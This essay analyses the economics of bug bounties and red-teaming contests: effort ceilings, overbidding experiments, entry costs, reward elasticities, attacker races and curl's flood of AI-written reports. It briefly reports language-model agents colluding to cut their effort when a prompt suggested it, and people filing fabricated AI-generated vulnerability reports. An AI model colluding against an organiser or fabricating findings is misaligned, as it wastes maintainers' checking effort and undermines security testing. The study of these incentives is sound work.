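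Google's reviewers treat bugs with the same underlying cause as duplicates, and Wang and colleagues remove these duplicates before counting what the programme achieved. Competition limits the wasted effort somewhat. In the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), each hacker works less when more hackers are looking for the same type of vulnerability, because each is less likely to find it first. Even without duplicates, each further bug is harder to find. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), which studied 35 public bounty programmes, assumes that the chance of finding each further bug is a fixed fraction of the chance of finding the one before. If that fraction is 80%, the fifth bug is 41% as likely to be found as the first.

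Total effort can be a poor measure of discovery even when nobody duplicates anyone else's work. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) studies players who pay for one random draw at a time, see the result and decide whether to continue. The best draw submitted wins. If there is no limit on the number of draws, the players together spend exactly the value of the prize on average, however many of them there are, so no contest size could do better on total effort.

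If the prize is $10,000 and a draw costs $100, there are about 100 draws in total whether two or ten people take part, but the results still differ. With two players, each continues until they have a draw in the top 2%. With ten, the competition discourages them and each stops at a draw in the top 10%. By the paper's formulas, the winning draw is on average in the top 0.67% of possible results with two players and the top 0.91% with ten. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that two players are always best when search is unlimited. Larger groups can be better if each player has only a few draws and a rare draw is far more valuable than the rest, as may be the case in a short contest to find catastrophic failures in an AI model.

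The organiser also has to pay for checking testers' reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a race for severe bugs between honest researchers and attackers, in which the organiser pays only for the first valid report. The organiser's costs are bounties, damage from attacks, and the work of checking reports, which grows with the researchers' total effort. In the paper's main calculation, stricter entry requirements cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search harder, but total effort falls and attackers find more of the bugs first.

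If checking is free, the loss of researchers raises the organiser's costs by 9%. With a moderate checking burden the increase is only 0.4%, and with a heavier one the organiser is better off with fewer researchers. This assumes the organiser leaves the bounty unchanged. An organiser who can adjust the bounty never gains from the stricter requirements in these calculations, because lowering the bounty also reduces the number of reports.

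## Whether people and AI agents play the equilibrium

All the predictions so far assume that testers play a Nash equilibrium. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories since 1989. In the lottery contest, people usually spend more than the equilibrium amount (overbidding). An organiser would welcome the same overbidding from testers outside the laboratory.

### How much people overspend

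In a typical experiment, each participant gets some money and can spend it on chances to win a prize. A computer draws the winner, and nobody gets back what they spent. Participants often play 20 or 30 rounds.

Sheremeta reviewed 30 such studies in 2013, and 28 of them found statistically significant overbidding. In the median study, players spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. Overbidding was among the mildest in the first experiment, with the $8 prize, where players spent $2.24 on average instead of the equilibrium $2. In seven of the studies, players spent so much that they lost money on average.

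Overbidding can push total effort above the theoretical ceiling. In equilibrium, *n* equal contestants together spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, so they exceed its full value if they overbid by more than 1/(*n* − 1). This threshold is 100% for two players, 33% for four and 12.5% for nine. Totals calculated from the averages in Sheremeta's list exceeded the prize in 11 of the 13 four-player contests. The two exceptions limited each player's spending to half the prize or less. In the 18 two-player contests, the total never rose above 103% of the prize.

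The clearest evidence on group size comes from an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy, which Sheremeta describes. Players competed for a 1,000-point prize and could each spend up to 1,200 points. The last column below is total effort (average effort times the number of players) divided by the prize.

| Players | Equilibrium effort of each | Actual effort of each | Overbidding | Total effort as a multiple of the prize |
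|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 30% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 230% | 2.93 |

Each player spent as much in a group of nine as in a pair, although the theory predicts 60% less in the larger group. With nine players in a plain lottery contest, total spending was almost three times the value of the prize, and each player lost an average of 215 points a round.

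### Mistakes

One explanation is that people make mistakes. Economists model this with quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an effort *x* is proportional to

e^(*U*(*x*)/*μ*)

where *U*(*x*) is the expected payoff from *x*, given how the others play, and *μ* measures how error-prone people are. If one effort is worth $100 more than another and *μ* is $100, a player chooses the better one 2.7 times as often. As *μ* approaches zero, players stop making mistakes and the model gives the Nash equilibrium. If *μ* is very large, they choose at random between zero and the most they can spend.

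This model predicts that the spending limit will affect how much players spend, even when the limit is well above the equilibrium. Sheremeta tested this with four players competing for 120 points, where the equilibrium is 22.5. Players who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and players who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. A higher limit also made players richer, which may account for some of the difference.

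Mistakes can also explain why overbidding grows with the size of the group. With nine players in the Lim experiment, the equilibrium spend was 98.8 and the limit was 1,200, so a confused player could overspend by about 1,100 but underspend by at most 98.8.

Overspending in a lottery contest costs a tester surprisingly little. Suppose four testers each value winning at $10,000. In equilibrium, each spends $1,875 and expects a profit of $625. If one tester spends twice as much while the others stay at $1,875, that tester still expects a profit of $250, only $375 less, and the organiser gets another $1,875 of effort.

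### Enjoying the win

People may also like winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds of an ordinary contest, Sheremeta asked participants to compete once more for a prize of zero, telling them they would still have to pay for their efforts. More than 40% spent something. Those who spent more in this round had also tended to spend more when there was a prize, with a correlation of 0.31. Some of them may have been confused or thought that the experimenter expected them to spend.

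If winning brings pleasure worth *w* on top of a prize worth *v*, the equilibrium effort rises to (*v* + *w*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*². To explain spending in the Lim experiment, the pleasure would have to be worth about 300 points in pairs, 611 in groups of four and 2,301 in groups of nine. A fixed liking for winning therefore can't explain the results, and it is hard to believe that beating eight people feels almost eight times better than beating one.

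Even if enjoyment explained all of it, the ceiling would still hold, because enjoyment is part of a tester's valuation. But mistakes can raise total effort above what winning is worth to anyone.

Some people also care how they do compared with others. Mago and colleagues estimated that 67% of their participants wanted to earn more than their rivals, and 51% got some pleasure from winning itself. Someone who wants to come out ahead may accept a loss if it makes a rival lose more.

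### Misjudging the odds

In a lottery contest, testers' overconfidence about being better than their rivals can make them spend either more or less than the equilibrium amount. Suppose each player wrongly believes that their own spending counts double. With two players and a prize of 1,000 points, each would spend 222 points, less than the equilibrium of 250, because each thinks they are already ahead. With nine players, each would spend 160 instead of 98.8, and their total spending would be 1.44 times the prize.

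But overconfidence of this kind can't explain efforts as high as those in the Lim experiment. If a player has spent *x* and the rivals have spent *Y* in total, one more point raises the player's chance of winning by *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)². This is never more than 1/(4*x*), whatever *Y* is, and the same limit applies if the player thinks their own spending counts double or tenfold. A player who has already spent a quarter of the prize, which was 250 points, therefore can't expect to gain by spending more. All three groups averaged more than 300. Players who wanted only the money and understood the rules should have stopped by 250, even if they were completely wrong about their rivals.

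People also tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. Baharad and Nitzan used a standard estimate of this bias to calculate its effect on a lottery contest. Two players would each spend 13% of the prize instead of 25%, while fifteen would each spend 7% instead of 6%. By the same formula, nine players would spend about 14% less than the equilibrium amount, so this bias can't explain the Lim results either.

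Mistakes therefore seem the best single explanation for the large groups, probably combined with some pleasure in winning or in beating others. Overconfidence may matter more in red-teaming than in these experiments, where a computer drew the winner and participants had no skill to overestimate.

### Which predictions survive

The theory predicts the direction of effects better than the amounts people spend. Total effort rises with the number of players, as predicted, and people who dislike risk spend less. Equal players behave very differently from one another, although the theory predicts they will behave alike. In an experiment by Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, four players competed for 80 points, and in equilibrium each would have spent 15. They spent 26.2 on average, and spending varied widely between people and between rounds for the same person.

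The same experiment compared a draw for the whole prize with splitting it in proportion to effort. In theory, people who don't mind risk should spend the same either way. Participants spent less when they shared the prize, and their spending moved closer to the equilibrium over time. Sharing gives players clearer feedback and leaves no winner to envy, so an organiser who wants overbidding should prefer a single winner.

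People also overbid in all-pay auctions, but Sheremeta notes that average effort in rank-order tournaments is close to the theory's predictions. In a rank-order tournament, each contestant's result is their effort plus some luck, and the best result wins. Red-teaming is arguably more like this than like a raffle.

### Whether testers would overspend too

Laboratory participants mostly spend money that the experimenter has just given them. Price and Sheremeta found that people spend less in a contest if they have earned the money first, or if they receive it a little at a time. Testers work in their own evenings and pay their own computing bills, so they will probably overspend less than laboratory participants do.

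Testers who keep losing can also leave for something better to do, whereas laboratory participants who spend nothing still have to sit through the session and may get bored. Judging by the figures above, if the biggest losers leave a field of nine until only two people remain, total effort will fall from almost three times the prize to less than the prize. An organiser who runs a single contest, or who can keep attracting newcomers, is more likely to benefit from overbidding than one who relies on the same people every month.

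Losses may teach testers to spend less, but this is hard to learn from experience. In the example with four testers, someone who doubles their effort wins 40% of the time instead of 25%, but earns $375 less per contest on average. They will remember winning more often, but they would have to enter many contests to notice the lower earnings, and most testers won't enter that many.

Rivals can make the problem worse. In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), an experiment with opposing teams, contestants tended to respond to a rival's exceptionally high effort with far more effort than was worthwhile. The excess was smaller when the rival's effort was close to the equilibrium. If testers react the same way, a public leaderboard could keep them working longer than is worthwhile for them.

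Testers who can talk to one another may instead agree to make little effort. When Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang let two contestants communicate, the contestants usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Such agreements are easier for two people in a laboratory than for a large crowd of strangers, but a contest with a shortlist of two would be vulnerable to them.

An organiser should therefore not plan on getting more effort than the prize is worth. Testers could easily put in more than that in a first contest with many entrants, but as a group they would make a loss.

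### A test of rules that favour the weaker contestant

These experiments mostly give every player the same valuation. No experiment seems to have tested Kawamori's rules for testers with different valuations. *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) comes closest. It studies how to get more effort out of two unequal contestants when the organiser knows what winning is worth to each.

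The experiment had 240 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Bonn. They competed in pairs in an all-pay auction, where winning was worth 180 talers to the stronger contestant and 60 to the weaker. Both contestants knew these values. (Talers were an experimental currency, with 60 worth one euro.) Participants played 40 rounds against changing opponents and swapped roles halfway through.

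In theory, the weaker contestant often makes no effort, like B against A. The organiser can counter this by capping effort or by favouring the weaker contestant in ties. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues compared five combinations of these rules, with 48 participants in each. The table gives predicted and observed average effort in talers, using the last ten rounds in each role.

| Cap on effort | Who wins a tie | Stronger: predicted, observed | Weaker: predicted, observed | Total: predicted, observed |
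|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (too high to matter) | Coin toss | 30.0, 33.3 | 10.0, 12.4 | 40.0, 45.7 |
| 29 | Coin toss | 29.0, 25.2 | 29.0, 20.2 | 58.0, 45.4 |
| 53 | Coin toss | 30.0, 35.2 | 10.0, 17.5 | 40.0, 52.8 |
| 53 | Weaker, five times in six | 33.3, 25.7 | 47.0, 26.1 | 80.3, 51.9 |
| 53 | Weaker, always | 23.4, 27.0 | 45.2, 31.2 | 68.6, 58.2 |

The cap of 29 is just under half the weaker contestant's valuation, like the $3,000 cap for A and B. It should have raised total effort by 45%, but it made no difference. The weaker contestants worked harder, but the stronger ones cut back by about as much.

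In theory, the rule that gave the weaker contestant most ties should have elicited the most total effort of the rules tested, 80.3. Actual effort was only 51.9, not significantly different from that in the plain auction. The paper's formula implies that a cap of 45, with the weaker contestant winning three-quarters of ties, would raise the predicted total to 90.

Giving the weaker contestant every tie, the simplest way of favouring them, elicited the most total effort. The paper's main text describes the differences in total effort as not statistically significant, but an appendix table shows that this rule elicited significantly more than either the plain auction or the strict cap (p = 0.006 for both). These are two of ten comparisons, so they should be treated with some caution. The gain over the plain auction was 12.5 talers, less than half of the 28.6 that the theory predicts.

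Favouring the weaker contestant helped participation more than total effort. Under the last rule, the weaker contestants spent two and a half times as much as in the plain auction, and slightly more than the stronger ones. Red-teaming benefits from variety, so the added participation could be worthwhile even if total effort is no higher.

But the stronger contestants' average profit fell from 106.9 talers to 32.5. Participants in Bonn couldn't leave, while a skilled tester who sees that the rules are tilted against them may enter another contest.

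### Players who reason a few steps ahead

Stronger contestants often spent nothing, which was the oddest behaviour in the experiment. This was a mistake, because almost any other amount would have earned them more on average. Fear of losses doesn't explain it, because when both contestants often spend nothing, as they did under two of the rules, either could profit by spending slightly more. Quantal response doesn't explain it well either, because it predicts mistakes spread over many amounts, while these contestants mostly chose zero or the cap.

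Llorente-Saguer and colleagues find that the level-k model, in which players reason only a few steps ahead, fits better. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the rival, for example by picking an amount at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. Few people seem to go beyond level 3.

Take the cap of 53 with the weaker contestant winning five ties in six:

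- At level 1, each contestant expects a random amount from the other, so both spend 53, which almost always wins.
- At level 2, the stronger contestant expects the weaker to spend 53. Matching that would win one time in six, which is worth 30 talers, so the stronger contestant spends nothing. The weaker contestant's chance would be worth 50, which is also less than 53, so they spend nothing too.
- At level 3, each expects the other to spend nothing and tries to win with a tenth of a taler.

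A mixture of such players produces the peaks at zero and at the cap. The model also explains why stronger contestants chose the cap more often when a coin toss decided ties. A 50% chance of winning 180 talers is worth 90 on average, so a level-2 player is willing to spend 53.

The model is flexible, however. The paper tries three descriptions of level-0 players, and under each, some level of reasoning leads to spending nothing or almost nothing. The model also can't explain why participants' choices depended on what they and their opponents had done in the previous round.

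Level-k reasoning is another reason to prefer the $9,900 threshold to Kawamori's three-tester rule, because A doesn't need to reason about B and C to see that meeting the threshold is profitable.

The results for the strict cap suggest, though, that A may ignore a gain of $100, which is only 1% of A's valuation. Given how others actually played, spending the full 29 talers earned stronger contestants at least 45 talers more than any other choice, or 25% of their valuation, and they did it 84% of the time. It earned weaker contestants only about 3 talers more, or 5% of their valuation. They did it 68% of the time and spent nothing 22% of the time.

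### Language models as contestants

AI agents can also compete for red-teaming prizes, and they may not make the same mistakes as people, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, May 2026) collected fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games and found none on Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. No such comparison appears to have come out since.

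Teo argues that models should play closer to the equilibrium than people do in well-known games, because textbooks in their training data contain the solutions. People make errors because they have to work out an answer with limited time and attention. The equilibrium of the lottery contest is a standard formula, so on this view a model would apply it.

If that is right, replacing people with AI agents could greatly reduce total effort. Nine agents that played the equilibrium in the Lim experiment would together spend 0.89 times the prize, less than a third of what the nine people spent. But Teo expects models to make errors of their own in unfamiliar games, so this may not hold under unusual rules like Kawamori's, which textbooks don't cover.

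The best evidence for Teo's view comes from a guessing game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is zero, but people typically start at around 37. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that models in a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues guessed around 18. But this game tests only how far ahead players reason, and choosing a different number takes no extra effort.

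*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and is the largest test to include an all-pay auction. The models seem to compete in similar ways, as all of them scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on a competitiveness index. The index pools the all-pay auction with two ordinary auctions and a game about dividing troops between battlefields, and it doesn't show whether models spent more or less than the equilibrium in the all-pay auction. The study had no human participants, and the strongest models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination.

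In ordinary auctions, where losers pay nothing, models and people err in different directions. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. People tend to bid more than that. Shah, Zhu and Jiang (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that most models that departed from the best strategy bid less. Like people, the models did worse in auctions where the winner pays their own bid, and better when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide when to drop out.

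This is weak evidence that AI agents would overbid less than people in a contest, because the main models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are several generations old, and because bidding too low in an auction where losers pay nothing is a different error from working too little for a prize.

### How models divide a fixed effort

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) had people and language models compete directly in a contest where each entrant divided a fixed budget of 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. In the final tournament, 207 entries from people and 207 from language models all played one another.

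People took all of the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. The most successful entries concentrated on about five states without completely abandoning the others. Many of the models made 10 to 12 trips to most states, which is close to an even split and easy to beat.

The models' scores varied a lot. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 294 points, compared with 206.5 for an average entry and 357 for the winner. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's may well do better. Unspent trips were worth nothing, so the tournament tested only how entrants divide their effort.

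The similarity between the models' entries may matter more for red-teaming than their low scores. Dagaev and colleagues found that 85% of the numbers in those entries ended in 0, 1 or 2. If agents built on the same model also tend to try the same attacks, ten of them will find many of the same flaws, and an organiser would get less from them than from ten people.

### Learning and collusion

AI agents may also learn from losses differently than people do. In the June paper, Teo tested models from the Qwen 2.5 family in a ten-round game where players can contribute to a common fund. People start by contributing about half of what they have and gradually give less as they see others hold back. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, and they didn't cut back in the last round even when they were told it was the last. Teo concludes that these models choose a strategy that suits the type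 of game and then stick to it.

An AI tester that behaved like this would keep overspending if it started too high. But the result doesn't hold for all models. In similar games, Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, so it took the end of the game into account.

Affonso also found that how often models cooperated ranged from 1.5% of the time for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a contest, testers cooperate by all doing less work for the same prize. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which the instructions suggested that agents bid well below the equilibrium to signal cooperation, and bid high to punish anyone who took advantage. Over ten rounds, the agents reduced their bids together until they were close to the best outcome for the group. This shows that models can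 collude when somebody suggests it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

In a real contest, the person who runs an AI agent usually decides how much to spend on computing, and the agent decides only how to use that computing. Total effort then depends on whether the person plays the equilibrium. Someone who enjoys winning or overrates their agent can overspend on computing just as easily as someone searching by hand can put in too much effort.

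## Who enters, and how testers respond to larger rewards

Unlike laboratory participants, testers can ignore a contest altogether. When a contest rule elicits the maximum possible total effort, every tester's expected payoff is zero, the same as from staying away. If getting started takes any additional time or money, testers do better by staying away.

### What it costs to enter

Suppose a tester has to spend *k* before the search can begin. This covers reading the rules, setting up accounts and learning how the system works, plus any profit the tester could have expected from another contest. Tester *i* enters only if the expected payoff is at least *k*, so

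*x*ᵢ + *k* ≤ *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ

Adding this up over everyone who enters shows that total effort plus all entry costs can't exceed the highest valuation, which lowers the ceiling on effort. If A's entry cost is $500, no rule can get more than $9,500 of effort out of A. The $9,900 offer now gets no effort, because A would lose $400 by accepting it. If A, B and C all enter at $500 each, the ceiling on their total effort falls to $8,500.

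In a raffle among *n* equal testers, each has an expected payoff of *v*/*n*² before subtracting the entry cost *k*. Testers keep entering until this payoff falls to *k*. The following results are for a valuation *v* of $10,000.

| Entry cost | Testers who enter | Total effort | Total entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 20 | $9,500 | $500 |
| $100 | 10 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| $400 | 5 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
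| $2,500 | 2 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

In these examples the last tester to enter just breaks even, so effort and entry costs add up to the $10,000 prize. Only the effort benefits the organiser. Cutting the entry cost from $400 to $100, perhaps by providing ready-made test accounts and better documentation, would bring in five more testers and $1,000 more effort for the same prize.

Making the odds of winning depend more steeply on effort risks discouraging entry. In an all-pay auction, where the highest effort always wins, two equal testers expect no profit from competing, so they can't both be certain to enter if there is an entry cost. Suppose each values winning at $10,000, faces an entry cost of $1,000, and can see who has entered before choosing their effort. In one equilibrium, only one of them enters, and wins without doing any work. In another, each enters 90% of the time, so both enter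 in 81% of contests, and total effort averages $8,100. A raffle between the same two testers yields only $5,000 of effort, but both always enter, because each expects to keep $1,500 after the entry cost.

An organiser who wants testers to take part reliably therefore has to leave them some profit. Bug bounties provide the best data on how much more testers search when the reward is larger. They pay for each bug instead of awarding one prize, but testers face the same decision about whether to start.

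### Google's larger rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug-bounty programme, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum reward in the top tier, which covers bugs in Google's most sensitive systems, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the 6 months after it. Their data cover 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 testers. They excluded bugs from special grants and in-person events, which might have attracted testers for other reasons. Their comparison group was two Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software, with 367 vulnerabilities from 199 testers.

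The main programme received 12.9 more bugs a month after the change, a 37% increase, while the comparison programmes received 11% more. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly testers responded by calculating elasticity, the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means that bugs increased by the same percentage as rewards. The categories below overlap, and the monthly figures for top-tier bugs are calculated from their shares of the total.

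| Kind of bug | Monthly bugs before | Monthly bugs after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The interval for top-tier bugs is wide because there were few, about 6 in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the 6 months after. If there had been 12 in the earlier period instead of 6, the elasticity would have been about 3. Google also redrew the categories in its reward table in July 2024, so reviewers may have sorted bugs slightly differently afterward.

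It is less clear that the larger rewards caused the rise in the total, because bug numbers may have been growing anyway. To account for this, Wang and colleagues also fitted a line to the monthly numbers on each side of July 2024 and measured the gap between the lines at that point. For all bugs, the gap was 10 more a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more, so there may have been no jump. For top-tier bugs, the gap was 2.3 more a month, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028). This result is only suggestive, because it comes from one of several such tests.

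The rise in the total also disappears when bugs in Google Cloud, which had made up about 40% of the programme, are excluded. Google launched a separate Cloud programme in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted reports. But a large grant in December drew some of the best testers away from the rest of the programme, which could have hidden a real increase there. Top-tier and high-merit bugs still increased without Cloud, so the evidence that testers respond to rewards is much stronger for the most valuable bugs than for bugs in general.

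Another weakness of the elasticities is that the average reward depends on what testers find. In the comparison programmes it rose by 76% even though Google hadn't changed the posted amounts. Some of the 177% rise in the main programme must also come from testers finding better bugs, so dividing by the full rise understates how strongly testers respond to larger rewards.

### Professional and incidental testers

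About the same number of newcomers joined each month after the change as before, but several found more bugs in their first six months than almost any earlier newcomer had. None of these productive newcomers had moved over from another Google programme. Testers who took part before the change also found more top-tier and high-merit bugs after it.

Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing testers into two types. Professionals earn much of their income from finding bugs and go where the pay is best. Incidental testers, who are the majority, search as a hobby or come across a bug while using a product. They need a large enough reward to bother writing up the bug, but raising the reward further has little effect on them.

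This fits the figures, although the data don't cover the testers' jobs or their work for other companies. If it is right, Google may have drawn some of its new professionals from programmes that hadn't raised their rewards. An organiser who raised a prize at the same time as everyone else would probably get a smaller response.

### A small response on HackerOne

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used its records from August 2014 to January 2020, with over 3,800 monthly observations of individual programmes. Doubling the bounty went with about half an extra valid report a month, in programmes that typically received four. That is an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, and they conclude that testers mostly have other motives than money. (Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in telling small companies that modest bounties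 are enough.)

The result is close to Google's 0.21 for all bugs, but the agreement is less reassuring because both figures have much the same problem. Sridhar and Ng had no data on each bug's severity, so they think their estimate is probably too low. A month with one severe bug has a high average bounty and few reports, which makes high bounties look ineffective.

HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers want exposure and hardly care about the bounty, while the best testers have other options and do care. That agrees with Google's experience. But well-known companies don't attract many more testers, even though they should if testers want to impress people. A company at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers received only 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. Perhaps testers care more about their standing among other testers than about whose bugs they find.

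### What these responses say about valuations

A weak response to money could mean that most of a tester's valuation comes from something else. Suppose each bug brings a tester the cash reward plus a fixed benefit in reputation or enjoyment, and effort is proportional to their sum, as it is among equal testers in a Tullock contest. If the number of bugs found is also proportional to effort, Google's 37% increase implies that the other benefit is worth about $5,800 a bug, nearly four times the old average reward of $1,507.

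But bugs get harder to find as testers use up the easy ones. If the number found rises only with the square root of effort, the same increase implies a benefit of about $1,600. We can't tell from the figures alone which estimate is closer, and so how much of the valuation is cash.

Neither version can explain the top tier, where bugs increased tenfold while the average reward roughly doubled. Adding a fixed benefit to the cash can only weaken testers' response to cash. Testers must have moved effort there from elsewhere, and some of it probably came from Google's ordinary applications, where bugs fell from about 10 a month to 7.

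An organiser can learn even less from the data about any one person. Suppose a tester who cares only about money starts to look for top-tier bugs only after the maximum reward rises to $101,010. The search must cost this tester between about $1,570 and $5,050 if the chance of success is 5%, or between about $6,270 and $20,200 if it is 20%. The organiser knows neither the chance nor how many hours the tester spent. Changing a reward can therefore teach an organiser something about testers as a group, which helps in choosing a prize or a minimum standard, but it doesn't provide the personal figure on which the offer to A is based.

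### Racing against attackers

Some people who look for vulnerabilities will never enter a contest, because they intend to exploit what they find. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang model a race for a severe bug between *n* expert testers and *m* attackers. The bug exists with probability *K*. If a tester finds it first, the organiser pays a bounty *b* and the tester also gains *r* in reputation. If an attacker finds it first, the attacker gains *W* and the organiser loses *L*.

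Effort in this model is a search intensity between 0 and 1, and an intensity of *e* costs *c* × *e*²/2. (The original allows testers and attackers to have different costs.) In equilibrium

each tester's effort = *K* × (*b* + *r*)/((*n* + *m*) × *c*)

each attacker's effort = *K* × *W*/((*n* + *m*) × *c*)

The bounty that minimises the organiser's average cost is

*b* = ½ × (*L* + *W* − *r*) − ½ × *c* × (*n* + *m*) × (*n* + *m* − 1)/(*m* × *K*)

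Suppose two testers race two attackers to find a bug that has a 50% chance of existing, and searching at full intensity costs $4,000. An attack would cost the organiser $100,000 and earn the attacker $40,000, while a tester would gain $10,000 in reputation. With no bounty, an attacker finds the bug first 66% of the time. The best bounty is $17,000, which cuts this to 57%.

The organiser's average cost falls by only about $750, from $32,813 to $32,060. The bounty prevents some attacks, but the organiser also has to pay it when a tester would have won the race anyway.

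Reputation partly replaces cash. If winning brought a tester reputation worth another $10,000, the best bounty would be $5,000 lower. The best bounty is zero once the reputation is worth at least $4,000 more to a tester than the attack is worth to an attacker.

The model assumes that somebody always finds a bug that exists, so more searching changes only who finds it first. This assumption may fit a popular product that attackers probe constantly, but it fits a pre-release test less well, because attackers don't yet have access and the danger is that nobody finds the bug in time.

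### Rules that raise the cost of taking part

Since 2023 several bounty platforms have made it harder to take part, mostly to keep out poor reports written with AI. Oyama and colleagues list examples:

- Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.
- Immunefi limits new testers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a reward.
- GitHub now wants a working demonstration of every bug.
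- The Node.js project doesn't accept reports from newcomers without a track record.

These rules impose an entry cost on testers but not on attackers. Oyama and colleagues add this cost to a version of the race in which an expert joins only if the expected payoff covers it. In their main calculation, about two-thirds of the experts drop out, total effort falls by 60%, and attackers get to 41% more of the severe bugs first.

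By the paper's figures, if the bounty stays the same, the rules become worthwhile once checking makes up about 13% of the organiser's total cost from severe bugs, which includes attacks, bounties and checking. The more an attack would cost, the higher the checking burden has to be for the rules to be worthwhile. If attacks cost a little over three times as much as in the main calculation, the checking burden has to be four times as high, and at that point the organiser would be better off with no programme.

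A platform could easily miss that the organiser's protection has got worse, because each remaining expert's chance of being first to a given bug rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

The exact threshold doesn't mean much, because every report in the model comes from a genuine search. The calculation therefore leaves out the main benefit that the platforms want from the rules, which is fewer worthless reports. The model also counts against the rules by having attackers win most races, which seems far too pessimistic. When Oyama and colleagues assume that attackers win between 5% and 50% of races, the threshold falls, in some cases to about a seventh of its original level.

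The case against them is that they are imprecise. A filter that stopped only bad reports would save as much checking without reducing the search for flaws, but real filters make mistakes. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys to several programmes, reviewers closed the reports because they wanted proof that GitGuardian could have obtained only by carrying out an attack.

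### curl and the flood of AI-written reports

The curl project's solution was instead to stop paying. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, almost thirty years ago. In *The pressure*, he puts the number of installations at about 30 billion.

The curl project started its bug bounty in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people submitted AI-written reports that were often made up. The curl team then had to read more than 20 reports for each real vulnerability, up from 6 or 7.

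Entry costs explain why a modest bounty could attract so much junk. If a report takes $200 worth of work, a tester needs about a 17% chance of earning $1,150 to break even. If AI produces one for $5, a 1 in 230 chance is enough, and the organiser has to do the work of finding out that the report is worthless.

Before the bounty ended on January 31, 2026, Stenberg tried milder measures. The technology news site LWN reports that curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because international payments are burdensome to administer and a fee would also deter people with real findings.

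Ending rewards seemed to work at first. The flow of reports had "dried out substantially", Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026). But curl had left HackerOne at the same time, so the end of rewards may not have been the only reason. When curl went back to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, the reports returned. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, and nearly all the reports showed signs of AI.

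So ending the bounty didn't keep the volume down or stop people from finding real vulnerabilities. Money doesn't fully explain the earlier surge in reports. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Better AI tools are the most likely reason for the improvement in quality, since maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

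The number of reports has kept growing, although curl's policy still rules out any reward. Stenberg's weekly note of October 24, 2026 mentions about ten new reports a day. Two days later, curl began to handle all but the most serious reports in public so that more people could help check them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws, but says the maintainers are at their limit.

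Requiring a working demonstration as proof would no longer keep many people out. Writing one used to be a difficult part of a tester's job, but it now takes "just a prompt or two" (Stenberg, *ignore the slop*, 2026). Deposits and daily limits don't have this weakness, because AI doesn't make them easier to satisfy.

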